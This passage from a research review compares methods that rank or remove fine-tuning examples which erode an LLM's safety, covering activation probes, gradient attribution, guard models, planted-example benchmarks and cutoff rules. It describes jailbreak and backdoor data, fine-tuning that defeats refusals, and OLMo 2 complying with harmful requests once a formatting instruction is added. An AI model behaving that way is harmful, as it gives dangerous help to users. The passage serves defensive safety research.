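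The ranking clearly separates damaging examples from harmless ones, but it may partly be a ranking by length. The top 1,000 Alpaca answers for Llama 3.1 averaged 349 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset, and 872 were written point by point. The bottom 1,000 Dolly answers averaged fewer than 20 tokens for every model. A model trained on such short answers might respond to harmful requests too briefly to do harm, which would lower the ASR without strengthening refusal. Guan and colleagues' gradient outliers were mostly very short answers, so the two kinds of method can flag quite different examples.

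LARF took half an hour on one GPU to rank Alpaca with Llama 3.1. The gradient method from He and colleagues took three hours on four GPUs. Li and colleagues also report that LARF beat SEAL, but their SEAL figures for the top and bottom 1,000 examples are identical in all 18 tests. That is almost certainly a copying error, so the comparison is hard to trust.

Picking out the worst 1,000 examples is easier than making a whole dataset safe. In a more practical test, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and maths, removed the 2,000 that LARF ranked worst, and trained three models on the rest. This lowered the ASR on DirectHarm4 by an average of 2.7 percentage points compared with removing 2,000 at random. The largest drop was 6 points, on code, and one maths run showed no change. For Llama 3 70B trained on medical questions, the ASR fell only from 56.5% to 55.75%.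 Task scores stayed within a point of those from random removal.

### Probes and the compliance direction

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The usual kind multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds the results. A high total means the text probably has the property the probe was trained to detect. The weights form a direction in the space of activations, and the easiest way to get such a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of one group of texts from that of another. Cao and colleagues used a probe to find that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

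Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, refusals average (1, 5), and harmful answers to the same requests average (4, 5). The difference is (3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. The second number cancels, perhaps because it reflects the topic, which the two groups share. A training example with the hidden state (3, 9) scores 3.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call such a direction the compliance direction. They compute it from 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, averaging the activations over all the tokens of each response. They use the layer where the direction best separates the harmful answers from the refusals, which is layer 14 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and layer 19 in Qwen2.5. LARF's layers, chosen with an unrelated test, are each one lower, a difference that may only reflect different numbering.

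The score measures how far a training response would move the model from what it already does:

$$s(u,a)=\big(\bar h(u,a)-\bar h(u,a_0)\big)\cdot v$$

where $v$ is the compliance direction, $\bar h$ is the average activation over a response, $a$ is the response in the dataset, and $a_0$ is the response the original model would give to the prompt $u$. In the two-number example, if the model's own response had the state (1, 9), the shift would be 2.

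Generating $a_0$ for every prompt takes too long, so Zhang and colleagues substitute the activation at the prompt's last token. To check this shortcut, they compared average shifts with GPT-4's compliance grades across several datasets and found a correlation above 0.9. But those datasets included both compliant answers and refusals, which almost any reasonable score would separate, so the correlation is weak evidence that the shortcut can rank examples within a harmless set.

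One of the highest-ranked Dolly examples explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb to get out of school. Another is a long personal reflection on parenting. The lowest-ranked examples include one-sentence answers about a passage in the prompt. Brainstorming and open questions generally ranked high, while classification and information extraction ranked low.

Zhang and colleagues then drew 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the 20% that each method ranked worst, and trained on the remainder. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 on DirectHarm4, where the model's ASR before training was 11%.

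| Filter | ASR after Alpaca | ASR after Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.75% | 80.50% |
| GradSafe | 58.25% | 78.75% |
| Gradients, harmful minus safe | 52.00% | 71.50% |
| SEAL | 42.50% | 53.75% |
| LARF | 39.50% | 50.25% |
| DataShield | 32.50% | 47.00% |

Both activation methods beat both gradient methods here, but a model that complies with 47% of harmful requests is still far from safe. The experiment also had no control that removed examples at random, so some of the improvement could come from training on less data. Two rows of the published Dolly results are identical for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which is probably another copying error.

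LARF's gains are much larger in this table than in Li and colleagues' own removal test. Alpaca and Dolly do more damage before filtering, which leaves more for a filter to prevent. Li and colleagues' test also used a lighter form of LoRA, which changed only two of the seven weight matrices that Zhang and colleagues changed in each layer.

### Scoring with other models

Another method, also called *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), scores each example with three other models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) and averages the results, so it does not need the activations of the model being trained. A developer can rank a dataset once and reuse the ranking, although producing it requires the weights of the three scoring models.

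They also replace the single direction with 16 directions for unsafe answers and 16 for safe ones. An example scores high if more of its activation lies along the unsafe directions than along the safe ones. On Qwen3-4B trained on Dolly, this gave an attack success rate of 7.6% on one benchmark, compared with 19.3% for a simple difference of averages.

This study did include a random control. After training on all of Alpaca, Phi-3-medium complied with 76.0% of the requests in HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts. Removing a random 20% of the data lowered this to 70.2%, while removing the 20% that Wu and colleagues' method ranked worst lowered it to 23.5%. Random removal had a larger effect on Gemma 2 27B trained on Dolly, lowering its rate on a different benchmark from 55.1% to 42.3%. Without a control, a filter would have been credited with that drop.

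A second version keeps every example but excludes the riskiest passages of responses from the training loss. A token's activation also reflects earlier text, so a sentence after a dangerous one can look dangerous too. Wu and colleagues therefore score the change in risk from one token to the next. This version gave an average ASR of 14.9%, about the same as the 15.1% from removing whole examples.

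### Refusal-Teacher

Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, train a separate model, the Refusal-Teacher, partly to serve as a filter. They train it on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers. During training they keep recomputing a "refusal feature", the average hidden state of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones. An added loss term pushes the hidden states of harmful prompts towards this direction and those of harmless prompts away from it. This training widens the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, whereas the other methods use the separation a model already has.

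The finished filter deletes any training pair whose prompt has a cosine similarity to the refusal feature above a threshold. It ignores the response, so it would delete safe demonstrations along with unsafe examples.

The filter caught at least 99.9% of harmful prompts in four mixed datasets. It kept 97.7% of school maths problems but only 77.0% of the general instructions in AlpacaEval, so a developer could lose nearly a quarter of an ordinary instruction set. On harmful prompts from BeaverTails, which supplied its training data, the filter had an F1 of 93.4%, compared with 64.1% for Llama Guard 3. On JailbreakBench, which the filter had not been trained on, Llama Guard 3 did better, with 88.7% against 79.8%.

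Ham and colleagues use the filter while fine-tuning a base model, which has had no prior safety training, on the customer's data and safety data together. In a test where 10% of the customer's data was harmful, the filter cut the share of harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.6%. The share was low even without the filter because the model was also learning from safety data. Maths accuracy fell from 47.9% to 46.5% with the filter, but rose to 49.0% when the model also learned to imitate the teacher's refusals.

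### Tracing a harmful habit in OLMo 2

Most tests of filters use data that researchers have deliberately contaminated. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri instead traced a harmful behaviour that had arisen by accident.

The behaviour appeared in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. Each item in its preference data has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted one relatively more probable. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Other formatting instructions had a similar effect, and the effect was even stronger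 in the larger OLMo 2 32B.

To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one complied with only when given a formatting instruction. They ran both checkpoints' responses through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's. The probe was the mean of these 150 differences. Adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations made that checkpoint comply, but only when the request included a formatting instruction.

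They treated each training item the same way, subtracting the rejected response's activations from the accepted one's, and ranked the items by cosine similarity with the probe. In each of the top five, the accepted response complied with a crude or explicit request, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and the rejected response refused. This happened partly because GPT-4o had graded responses from several models against a rubric and the highest-graded response became the accepted one, so a compliant answer could beat a refusal.

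Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-ranked of about 378,000 items and repeated the preference training. On 120 real user prompts of the same form, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63% relative to training on the full dataset. Neither LESS nor a GPT-5-mini judge achieved as large a fall, although both did better than the probe when the fewest items were removed. Scores for maths and instruction following hardly changed, but the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

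Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those 30,000 items, instead of deleting them, trains the model to refuse in each case. This reduced harmful responses by 78%, with a small drop in maths performance.

Twenty language models wrote the responses in the dataset. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four most suspect models with a variant of the probe that compares each item with all 150 differences separately and keeps the highest match. Dropping every item with a response from any of those four reduced harmful responses by 84%. This probably removed far more data than the other interventions. If the 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of the items would contain a response from at least one of the four, compared with the 8% removed in the main test.

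Ranking the full dataset with the probe cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. These figures leave out the cost of building the probe. Finding the 150 requests took 3.2 million responses, because each checkpoint answered each of the 8,000 prompts 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without it. GPT-5-mini scored every response. At the judge's price per response, scoring them would cost roughly $2,100, though shorter texts would cost less. LESS used the same 150 requests, but the judge didn't need them.

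The probe also requires a model that already misbehaves, so it suits a developer who finds a problem after training and has the resources to retrain. A developer who wants to filter before any training has to use general references like LARF's. The Alignment Forum post on OLMo models found less encouraging results for other behaviours.

### What activations leave out

A gradient describes how training on an example would change the model, whereas an activation describes only how the model represents that example now. Kowal and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, work out what is lost by using activations instead of gradients.

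Their own method, Concept Influence, still uses gradients. It estimates how much training on an example would increase the model's activation along a concept's direction $v$. After dropping the Hessian, the estimate has the form

$$v^{\top} M\, \nabla_{a}\ell(z)$$

where $\nabla_a\ell(z)$ measures how the example's loss responds to the activations, and $M$ describes how a change in the weights that affects the training example's activations would also affect those of a test prompt. Treating $M$ as the identity matrix, which changes nothing it multiplies, removes the link between the two texts. Replacing the remaining gradient with a difference in activations then gives the shift score that Zhang and colleagues use. Leaving out the model's own response as well gives a plain projection onto $v$. That last step has a practical cost, because an example can score high even if the model would already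 have given much the same answer, in which case training on it changes little.

Kowal and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, each half bad and half good, by removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining. Concept Influence worked best, but it took 1,170 seconds on 1,000 examples, while the shift score took 142 and the plain projection 57. The faster scores did well on extreme opinions and bad medical advice, where the training data resembled the "evil" answers the researchers wanted to prevent. The plain projection sometimes failed completely on maths problems with wrong solutions, which don't resemble those answers even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse.

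The plain projection, the score that takes the least compute, did best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues trained a base Qwen2 model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on the whole collection raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the plain projection ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the difference in evil scores may have come from using less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of training.

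## Testing detectors on planted unsafe examples

Nobody knows exactly which examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set are unsafe, so researchers can't count how many a detector misses. Instead, they take a large collection that they trust to be harmless, plant a few examples already labelled unsafe, and run the detector without giving it the labels. A good detector ranks the planted examples above the rest.

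Pan and colleagues built two sets with planted unsafe examples to test DABUF, their gradient filter. The first contains 41,797 examples: 41,573 ordinary pairs, 97 unsafe ones from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 127 safe demonstrations. The second has 65 unsafe examples from XSTest-Response, a collection of model responses labelled for harm, and 121 safe demonstrations. They report a planted share below 0.025%, but their counts give 0.23% for the first set and 0.16% for the second.

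The safe demonstrations serve as distractors. They cover the same dangerous topics as the unsafe examples, but a detector should rank them with the harmless ones. Without them, a detector that flagged any mention of crime could get a perfect score.

### Scoring a ranking

Most detectors produce a ranked list, so the tester picks a number $K$ and looks at the $K$ highest-ranked examples. If the whole set contains $U$ unsafe examples and $h$ of them are in the top $K$, then

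$$\text{precision}=\frac{h}{K},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{h}{U},\qquad F_1=\frac{2h}{K+U}$$

The last expression is the usual F1, $2PR/(P+R)$, after simplifying.

The choice of $K$ limits the scores a detector can get. Pan and colleagues use $K=100$, but their second set has only 65 unsafe examples, so even a perfect detector gets a precision of 65% and an F1 of 79%. In the first set, it would get a precision of 97% and an F1 of 98%. Setting $K$ equal to $U$ makes precision and recall equal and lets a perfect detector score 100%.

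A small $K$ can also make a detector look much better than it is. Li, Zhao and colleagues planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones. With Llama-2, 90.4% of the ten examples that LESS ranked highest were harmful, but only 24.0% of the top 250 were, so about 190 of the 250 harmful examples ranked below the top 250.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't depend on a choice of $K$. A common way to compute it is to go down the list, note the precision at each unsafe example, and average the results:

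$$\text{AUPRC}\approx\frac1U\sum_{i=1}^{U}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th unsafe example. If a set has three unsafe examples and they come first, third and sixth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average is 0.72. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of unsafe examples, which is only 0.0023 in Pan and colleagues' first set.

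AUPRC figures from different papers may not be comparable. Li, Zhao and colleagues calculate AUPRC only over the top-ranked examples, so LESS could score 0.591 in a test where it missed three quarters of the harmful examples.

### Why rare examples are hard to find

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unsafe examples and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In the set of 41,797, it flags about 92 of the 97 unsafe examples and 417 of the other 41,700. Only 18% of the 509 examples it flags are unsafe.

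In general, with recall $R$, false-alarm rate $f$ and unsafe share $\pi$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. The same detector would look very different in other test sets:

| Unsafe examples | Harmless examples | Unsafe flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 5,700 | 60 | 99% |
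| 97 | 10,066 | 92 | 101 | 48% |
| 97 | 41,700 | 92 | 417 | 18% |

The detector would need a false-alarm rate of 0.22% to reach 50% precision in the largest set. To reach 90%, it could raise only about ten false alarms.

This problem can be easy to miss in published results. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for poisoned image-and-text data, has an average recall of 98.44% and a false-alarm rate of 5.38%, far better than its competitors. If 0.23% of the data were poisoned, only about 4% of the examples it flagged would be. In a test from *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, 6,000 examples of risky financial advice were mixed with 6,000 benign conversations, and a language-model judge chose 6,000 of the 12,000 to remove. The judge found 97.3% of the bad examples and removed only 163 good ones. With the same error rates, its precision on Pan and colleagues' set would be about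 8%, though a developer could raise it with a stricter cutoff.

AUC, the chance that a random unsafe example ranks above a random harmless one, also hides the problem. If all 97 unsafe examples ranked just below the top 1% of harmless ones, the AUC would be 0.99 but the AUPRC would be about 0.10. Researchers therefore prefer AUPRC when unsafe examples are rare.

How much low precision matters depends on which harmless examples the filter deletes. Losing 417 of 41,700 may do little harm, since that is only 1% of them. But if those 417 include all 127 safe demonstrations, the filter has removed the examples that help most to keep the model safe.

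### DABUF against the guard models

The table gives AUPRC scores on ToxicChat from Pan and colleagues' test and from *DATE-LM*, the benchmark for attribution methods. *DATE-LM* planted as many ToxicChat examples as Pan and colleagues did, but in a smaller set. Both tests included distractors.

| Detector | Pan and colleagues, 97 unsafe among 41,797 | *DATE-LM*, 97 unsafe among 10,163 |
|---|---|---|
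| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.117 | 0.214 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.303 | 0.423 |
| GradSafe | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| WildGuard | 0.445 | 0.551 |
| DABUF | 0.520 | not tested |

The four detectors included in both tests all scored higher on the smaller set. The base-rate calculation predicts this, because a set with a quarter as many harmless examples has fewer that outrank the unsafe ones. *DATE-LM* also used about half as many distractors, so set size may not explain the whole difference.

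DABUF scored highest on ToxicChat, but on XSTest-Response WildGuard scored 0.859 and DABUF 0.741. The most likely reason is that the two datasets label different things. XSTest-Response labels describe the response. The team that built WildGuard also produced this dataset, so the labels probably follow much the same idea of harm that WildGuard learned.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,166 messages that people had typed to the chatbot Vicuna and marked about 7% of them as toxic. A second label, "jailbreaking", marks messages meant to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, whether or not they succeeded. A classifier trained on the users' messages caught 83.5% of these attempts, while one trained on Vicuna's replies caught only 54.4%, so there must have been little sign of the attempt in many of the replies.

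*CourtGuard* (2026) audited cases where a safety classifier disagreed with ToxicChat's labels. It attributes most of the disagreements to noise, such as missing responses, and to a mismatch between the user's intent and the content of the response, as when the chatbot refused a jailbreak attempt. Pan and colleagues treat the jailbreaking label as a label for toxic responses. If some of their 97 "unsafe" examples are refused attempts, a guard model that correctly rates them safe is scored as wrong. DABUF looks for whatever its target examples have in common. Those targets also come from ToxicChat, so DABUF can adapt whether the labels mark jailbreak attempts or toxic responses.

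DABUF's lead on ToxicChat is also less secure than it looks. Each of the 97 unsafe examples directly contributes at most about 0.01 to the AUPRC, so moving seven or eight of them from far down WildGuard's list to the top would close the gap. DABUF's targets also came from the dataset it then ranked, and an example will usually be similar to an average that includes it. If the targets counted as successful detections, they raised DABUF's score.

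*DATE-LM* took its reference examples from outside the dataset. It didn't test DABUF, but LESS calculates nearly the same score, and with distractors LESS reached only 0.230 to 0.326 on ToxicChat, depending on the model. That is well below DABUF's 0.520, even though the smaller set should have been easier. On XSTest-Response, LESS scored between 0.616 and 0.744, closer to DABUF's result. The choice of targets and of model could both explain the difference on ToxicChat.

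Pan and colleagues have since replaced DABUF with the method that reduces noise from neutral words. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* reports that the new method outperforms the best earlier detectors, most of them moderation classifiers, at filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias.

### The effect of distractors

*DATE-LM* compares more detectors than Pan and colleagues did and measures the effect of distractors. Its harmless set contains 10,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection. This set is small enough for gradient methods to run on an 8-billion-parameter model. It plants unsafe examples from one source at a time: 97 from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-Response or 70 from JailbreakBench. Each test runs once without distractors and once with 66, 121 or 100 safe demonstrations added.

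The table gives the average AUPRC over the three sources. The last four methods use Llama 3.1 8B to compare each example with a few known unsafe ones. ShieldGemma and AEGIS-Defensive are guard models from Google and NVIDIA.

| Detector | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| GradSafe | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.525 | 0.483 |
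| AEGIS-Defensive | 0.332 | 0.314 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Without distractors, comparing hidden states detects unsafe examples almost perfectly and beats every guard model. Adding distractors lowers its score by 40 points, well below WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, whose scores hardly change. The gradient methods also lose 12 to 26 points. *DATE-LM* examined each method's 100 highest-ranked examples and found that a substantial share of those from the attribution methods were safe demonstrations.

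The scores for individual sources help explain the fall. Suppose a detector ranks all the unsafe examples and distractors above everything else, but in random order because it can't tell them apart. Its AUPRC will then be close to the share of unsafe examples in that combined group, which for ToxicChat is 97 out of 163, or 0.60.

| Planted source | Hidden-state similarity, no distractors | With distractors | Expected if it can't tell distractors from unsafe examples |
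|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.989 | 0.602 | about 0.60 |
| XSTest-Response | 0.999 | 0.638 | about 0.35 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.980 | 0.514 | about 0.41 |

On ToxicChat, the method seems to have separated the dataset's conversations from UltraChat's without distinguishing safe from unsafe at all, so its score of 0.989 without distractors is little evidence that it can detect harm. It distinguished safe from unsafe better on the other two sources, but not well enough to be a reliable filter.

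LESS did even worse on JailbreakBench, where its score with Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.767 to 0.114. A ranking with all 100 refusals first, followed by all 70 unsafe examples, would have scored about 0.24, so LESS must also have ranked many ordinary conversations above the unsafe examples.

GradSafe's results with and without distractors agree to three decimal places for all three sources, which is hard to believe. GradSafe scores only the prompt, so it should rank a refused harmful request as high as an answered one and lose accuracy when refusals are added. Most likely, the figures for one setting were copied into the other.

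Other methods outscored the guard models in some tests. On JailbreakBench without distractors, gradient cosine and LESS both scored 1.000 with the two smaller models, while WildGuard scored 0.989 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.985. On ToxicChat with distractors, hidden-state similarity scored 0.602 and WildGuard scored 0.551. But WildGuard needs no target examples and no access to the model being trained, and it beat every attribution method by a wide margin on XSTest-Response and JailbreakBench with distractors.

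The choice of target examples can decide whether attribution works. In its main tests, *DATE-LM* uses known unsafe prompts with their reference answers as targets. When it used a Pythia model's own unsafe answers to those prompts instead, the AUPRC of LESS fell from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench and from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-Response. Random rankings would score about 0.007 on both.

### Running times

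*DATE-LM* also reports how many hours each gradient method took for this task on a single A6000 graphics card. DataInf and EK-FAC are influence-function methods that approximate the Hessian correction.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
| LESS | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| DataInf | 1 | 10 | too costly |
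| EK-FAC | 4 | 12 | too costly |

The extra computation for the Hessian brought little benefit. On Llama 3.2 1B without distractors, EK-FAC scored 0.609 and DataInf 0.552, while the plain gradient cosine scored 0.686 in about a tenth of the time. The cosine's lead was larger with distractors, where it scored 0.510, EK-FAC 0.334 and DataInf 0.304.

Eight hours for about 10,000 examples is roughly three seconds per example. At that rate, scoring Tulu 3's 939,343 examples with an 8-billion-parameter model would take one card about a month, which explains the interest in shortcuts like SimpleLoRIF.

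These times exclude training. The attribution methods use models already trained on the unfiltered data, and that training took about 4 hours for each small model and 24 hours for the large one.

### What planted tests miss

In all of these tests, each set's unsafe examples come from a single source, a limitation Pan and colleagues acknowledge. In *DATE-LM*, the targets also come from that source. A detector can then succeed by recognising a writing style, a typical prompt length or a favourite topic. Distractors make this harder, but they don't test whether a detector can find unsafe examples that don't resemble its targets. A harder test would use targets from ToxicChat and plant examples from JailbreakBench, or plant examples from several sources at once.

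Near-perfect scores in a single-source test therefore call for caution. Li, Zhao and colleagues' method, RepT, combines the hidden state at the end of the prompt with the change to that state needed to start the response. It scored between 0.997 and 1.000 at finding their 250 harmful examples, compared with 0.591 to 0.728 for LESS. But the harmful examples all came from one source, and the set contained no refusals as distractors. *DATE-LM*'s hidden-state method scored almost as well under similar conditions, but adding distractors lowered its score.

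RepT also scored 1.000 at finding planted backdoor examples, while LESS scored between 0.048 and 0.113, sometimes no better than a random ranking. However, the search began with a prompt that already triggered the backdoor in the trained model, and someone screening data before training doesn't know the trigger.

A planted test also counts every example outside the planted group as harmless, including any that degrade safety. Li and colleagues, who built LARF, found such examples in ordinary fine-tuning sets. Any in Pan and colleagues' set would be among the 41,573 ordinary pairs, and a detector that ranked them high would lose points. Suppose a detector ranked 50 numbered lists that weaken a model's refusals first and all 97 planted examples directly after them. It would have made no mistakes, but its AUPRC would be about 0.45, the same as WildGuard's. Planted tests therefore favour detectors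 that judge an example's content over those that estimate its effect on the model.

Researchers can instead study a fault that arose by accident, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2. Such a case is more realistic, but without labels nobody can calculate precision or recall. The only way to check the detector is to remove the examples it flags and retrain the model.

Methods that find planted examples can still fail on ordinary training data. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* checked its methods on a mixture of bad financial advice and benign conversations. Among the methods other than the judge, a probe found 76.4% of the bad examples, EK-FAC 70.8% and a comparison of activations 67.6%, while random selection found 50.3%. For most habits learned from ordinary training data, the same methods did no better than random removal. Refusal was the exception, since removing the examples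 that taught the model to refuse did make it refuse less. Refusal may therefore depend on identifiable examples more than other habits do.

Even with known labels, the detector that finds more bad examples may not produce the safer model. In the financial-advice test, EK-FAC removed 4,249 of the 6,000 bad examples and the activation method removed 4,058. After retraining, the model gave misaligned answers 12.2% of the time with EK-FAC filtering and 6.1% with activation filtering. *TraceGuard* caught at least 90% of the poisoned examples in every test, but one attack's success measure rose slightly after filtering, from 93.1% to 94.0%. Recall weights every missed example equally, although a few of them may cause most of the harm.

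## Deciding how many examples to remove

Most detectors rank examples, and the developer still has to decide how many to remove. If the developer removes too few, enough unsafe data remains to undo the model's refusals, but removing too many wastes good data and may delete safe demonstrations. Researchers have set the cutoff at a fixed score, a fixed number of examples, a fixed share of the dataset, or a point fitted to the scores.

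### A fixed score

A fixed threshold removes every example that scores above a set value, such as GradSafe's 0.25. It has the advantage of deleting nothing from a clean upload if no example scores above that value.

Choosing the threshold is the hard part. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which describes a defence that blocks weight updates from harmful examples, uses a collection of known harmful examples to set it. The developer decides what share of them the defence must catch, then sets the threshold at the score that catches that share. For a detector that gives harmful examples high scores, catching 95% of 200 known examples means setting the threshold at the 190th highest score. Catching all 200 means setting it at the lowest score among them, which may be low enough to catch many harmless examples too.

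The best threshold in *Gradient Immunity* changed with the model, the kind of harmful data and the difficulty of the safe data. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful and harmless exchanges, harmful examples became harder to separate from safe ones as the number of harmful examples grew. Hu and colleagues reject fixed thresholds for fine-tuning services because customers' uploads differ too much for one value to suit them all, and a provider can't label a validation set for each upload. A fixed threshold makes more sense for a developer who repeatedly filters data from the same source with the same detector and model.

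### A fixed number

Pan and colleagues removed the 100 highest-ranked examples from each of their planted sets. In the ToxicChat set, 51 of the 100 that DABUF picked using Llama 3 were unsafe, so 46 of the 97 unsafe examples stayed in the data. That is far more than the ten that Qi and colleagues needed to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo, although those ten made up the whole fine-tuning set. In the XSTest-Response set, the same cutoff removed 57 unsafe examples and left eight or nine.

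Before retraining, *DATE-LM* removed only 30 examples from sets with at least 66 unsafe ones, so even a perfect detector would have left at least 36 unsafe examples.

Removing a fixed number of examples is useful for comparing detectors, since every detector deletes the same amount of data. A fixed number also suits manual review. If people have time to read 200 examples, they should read the 200 that the detector ranks as most suspicious. For automatic deletion, there is little reason to use a fixed number unless the developer already knows roughly how many unsafe examples there are.

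### A fixed share

Many filtering experiments remove 20% of the data. In their main tests of SEAL, Shen and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 20% of a set in which 19.6% of the examples were potentially unsafe. Li and colleagues followed SEAL in removing 2,000 of 10,000 examples, and Zhang and colleagues followed both. But these later experiments used ordinary instruction, code, medical and maths data, where there was no reason to expect 20% to be the right amount to remove.

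Removing 20% of the examples can be nearly enough for one dataset and far too little for another. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on Alpaca, removing the worst 20% lowered the model's attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 23.75% to 14.25%, close to the original model's 12.75%. When they fine-tuned it on Dolly, the same cut lowered the rate only from 79% to 60%.

Removing more than 20% of the examples would probably have helped on Dolly. Training on only the 1,000 Dolly examples that the same method ranked safest gave an ASR of 2%. Some of that difference must come from training on less data, but the result suggests that dangerous examples remained after the first 20% were removed and that the ranking could have identified them.

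Shen and colleagues varied how much of the data they kept when fine-tuning Merlinite-7B, a model derived from Mistral. Safety stayed close to the starting model's level when they kept anything from 20% to 80%. Within that range, usefulness fell as they kept less, but even at 20% the model was more useful than after training on all the data. A random 20% was about as safe as SEAL's top 20%, so the small size of the training set probably explains the safety at the low end better than SEAL's ranking does.

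Removing too much harmless data may barely reduce a model's performance. Shen and colleagues removed 10% of a set of entirely harmless instructions, and in 49.8% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers on the target task to those of a model trained on all the data.

### GradShield's fitted cutoff

GradShield, the filter from Hu and colleagues, sets the cutoff from the distribution of scores in the upload, so a provider doesn't need to know in advance what share of the data is harmful.

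The provider first fine-tunes the model on the whole upload and runs a safety test. If the model passes, the provider releases it and never computes a score. If it fails, the provider scores every example and fits two descriptions of the scores $s$. One is a single bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The other is a mixture of two:

$$p(s)=\pi\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+(1-\pi)\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)$$

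where $\pi$ is the share of examples that belong to the first curve. Two curves nearly always fit better than one because they have more adjustable numbers. GradShield therefore chooses the mixture only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than a set margin.

With two curves, the program assigns each example to one of them and puts the cutoff at the highest score in the lower group. With one curve, the cutoff is $\mu+2\sigma$. About 2.3% of a true bell curve lies above that point, so an upload with no distinct harmful group loses little data.

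The two rules can give different results. Suppose harmless examples score 0 on average and harmful ones score 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of the upload is harmful, the one-curve cutoff is 4.7, which catches about 90% of the harmful examples. If 30% is harmful, the harmful scores raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so the cutoff moves to 7.7 and catches 5% of them. Fitting two curves would put the cutoff near 3 in both cases and catch over 99% of the harmful examples.

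Used alone, the one-curve rule also can't remove more than 20% of an upload in one search, however much of the upload is harmful, because at most a fifth of the values in any distribution can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean.

After the cut, the provider fine-tunes the original model again on the remaining data and tests its safety. If the model is still unsafe, the program fits the curves to the remaining scores and lowers the cutoff. If it is safe but does the customer's task too poorly, the program raises the cutoff to restore some examples. Limits on each step keep the search from settling too early or jumping too far. If no cutoff produces a model that passes both tests within a set number of searches, the provider rejects the job.

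Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on sets of 1,000 examples that mixed dialogue summaries with openly harmful answers, and varied the share of harmful examples.

| Harmful share | ASR without filtering | ASR after one search | ASR after two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

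One search was enough when up to 30% of the examples were harmful. At 30%, the one-curve rule would have left at least 100 harmful examples, so the program almost certainly used two curves. Larger shares are harder partly because the same miss rate leaves more harmful examples in the data. Missing one in twenty leaves 5 out of 100, but 45 out of 900. At 90%, the first search barely changed the attack success rate. After the second, the model still complied with a quarter of harmful requests, which should fail any reasonable safety test.

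The usefulness test had little influence on these results. Without filtering, the model's summaries scored 0.52 when the fine-tuning set contained 900 good examples and 0.51 when it contained only 100, compared with 0.34 before fine-tuning. A model that can learn the task from 100 good examples will pass the test even if the filter deletes hundreds of others. The experiment therefore can't show how much such deletions would reduce performance on a harder task.

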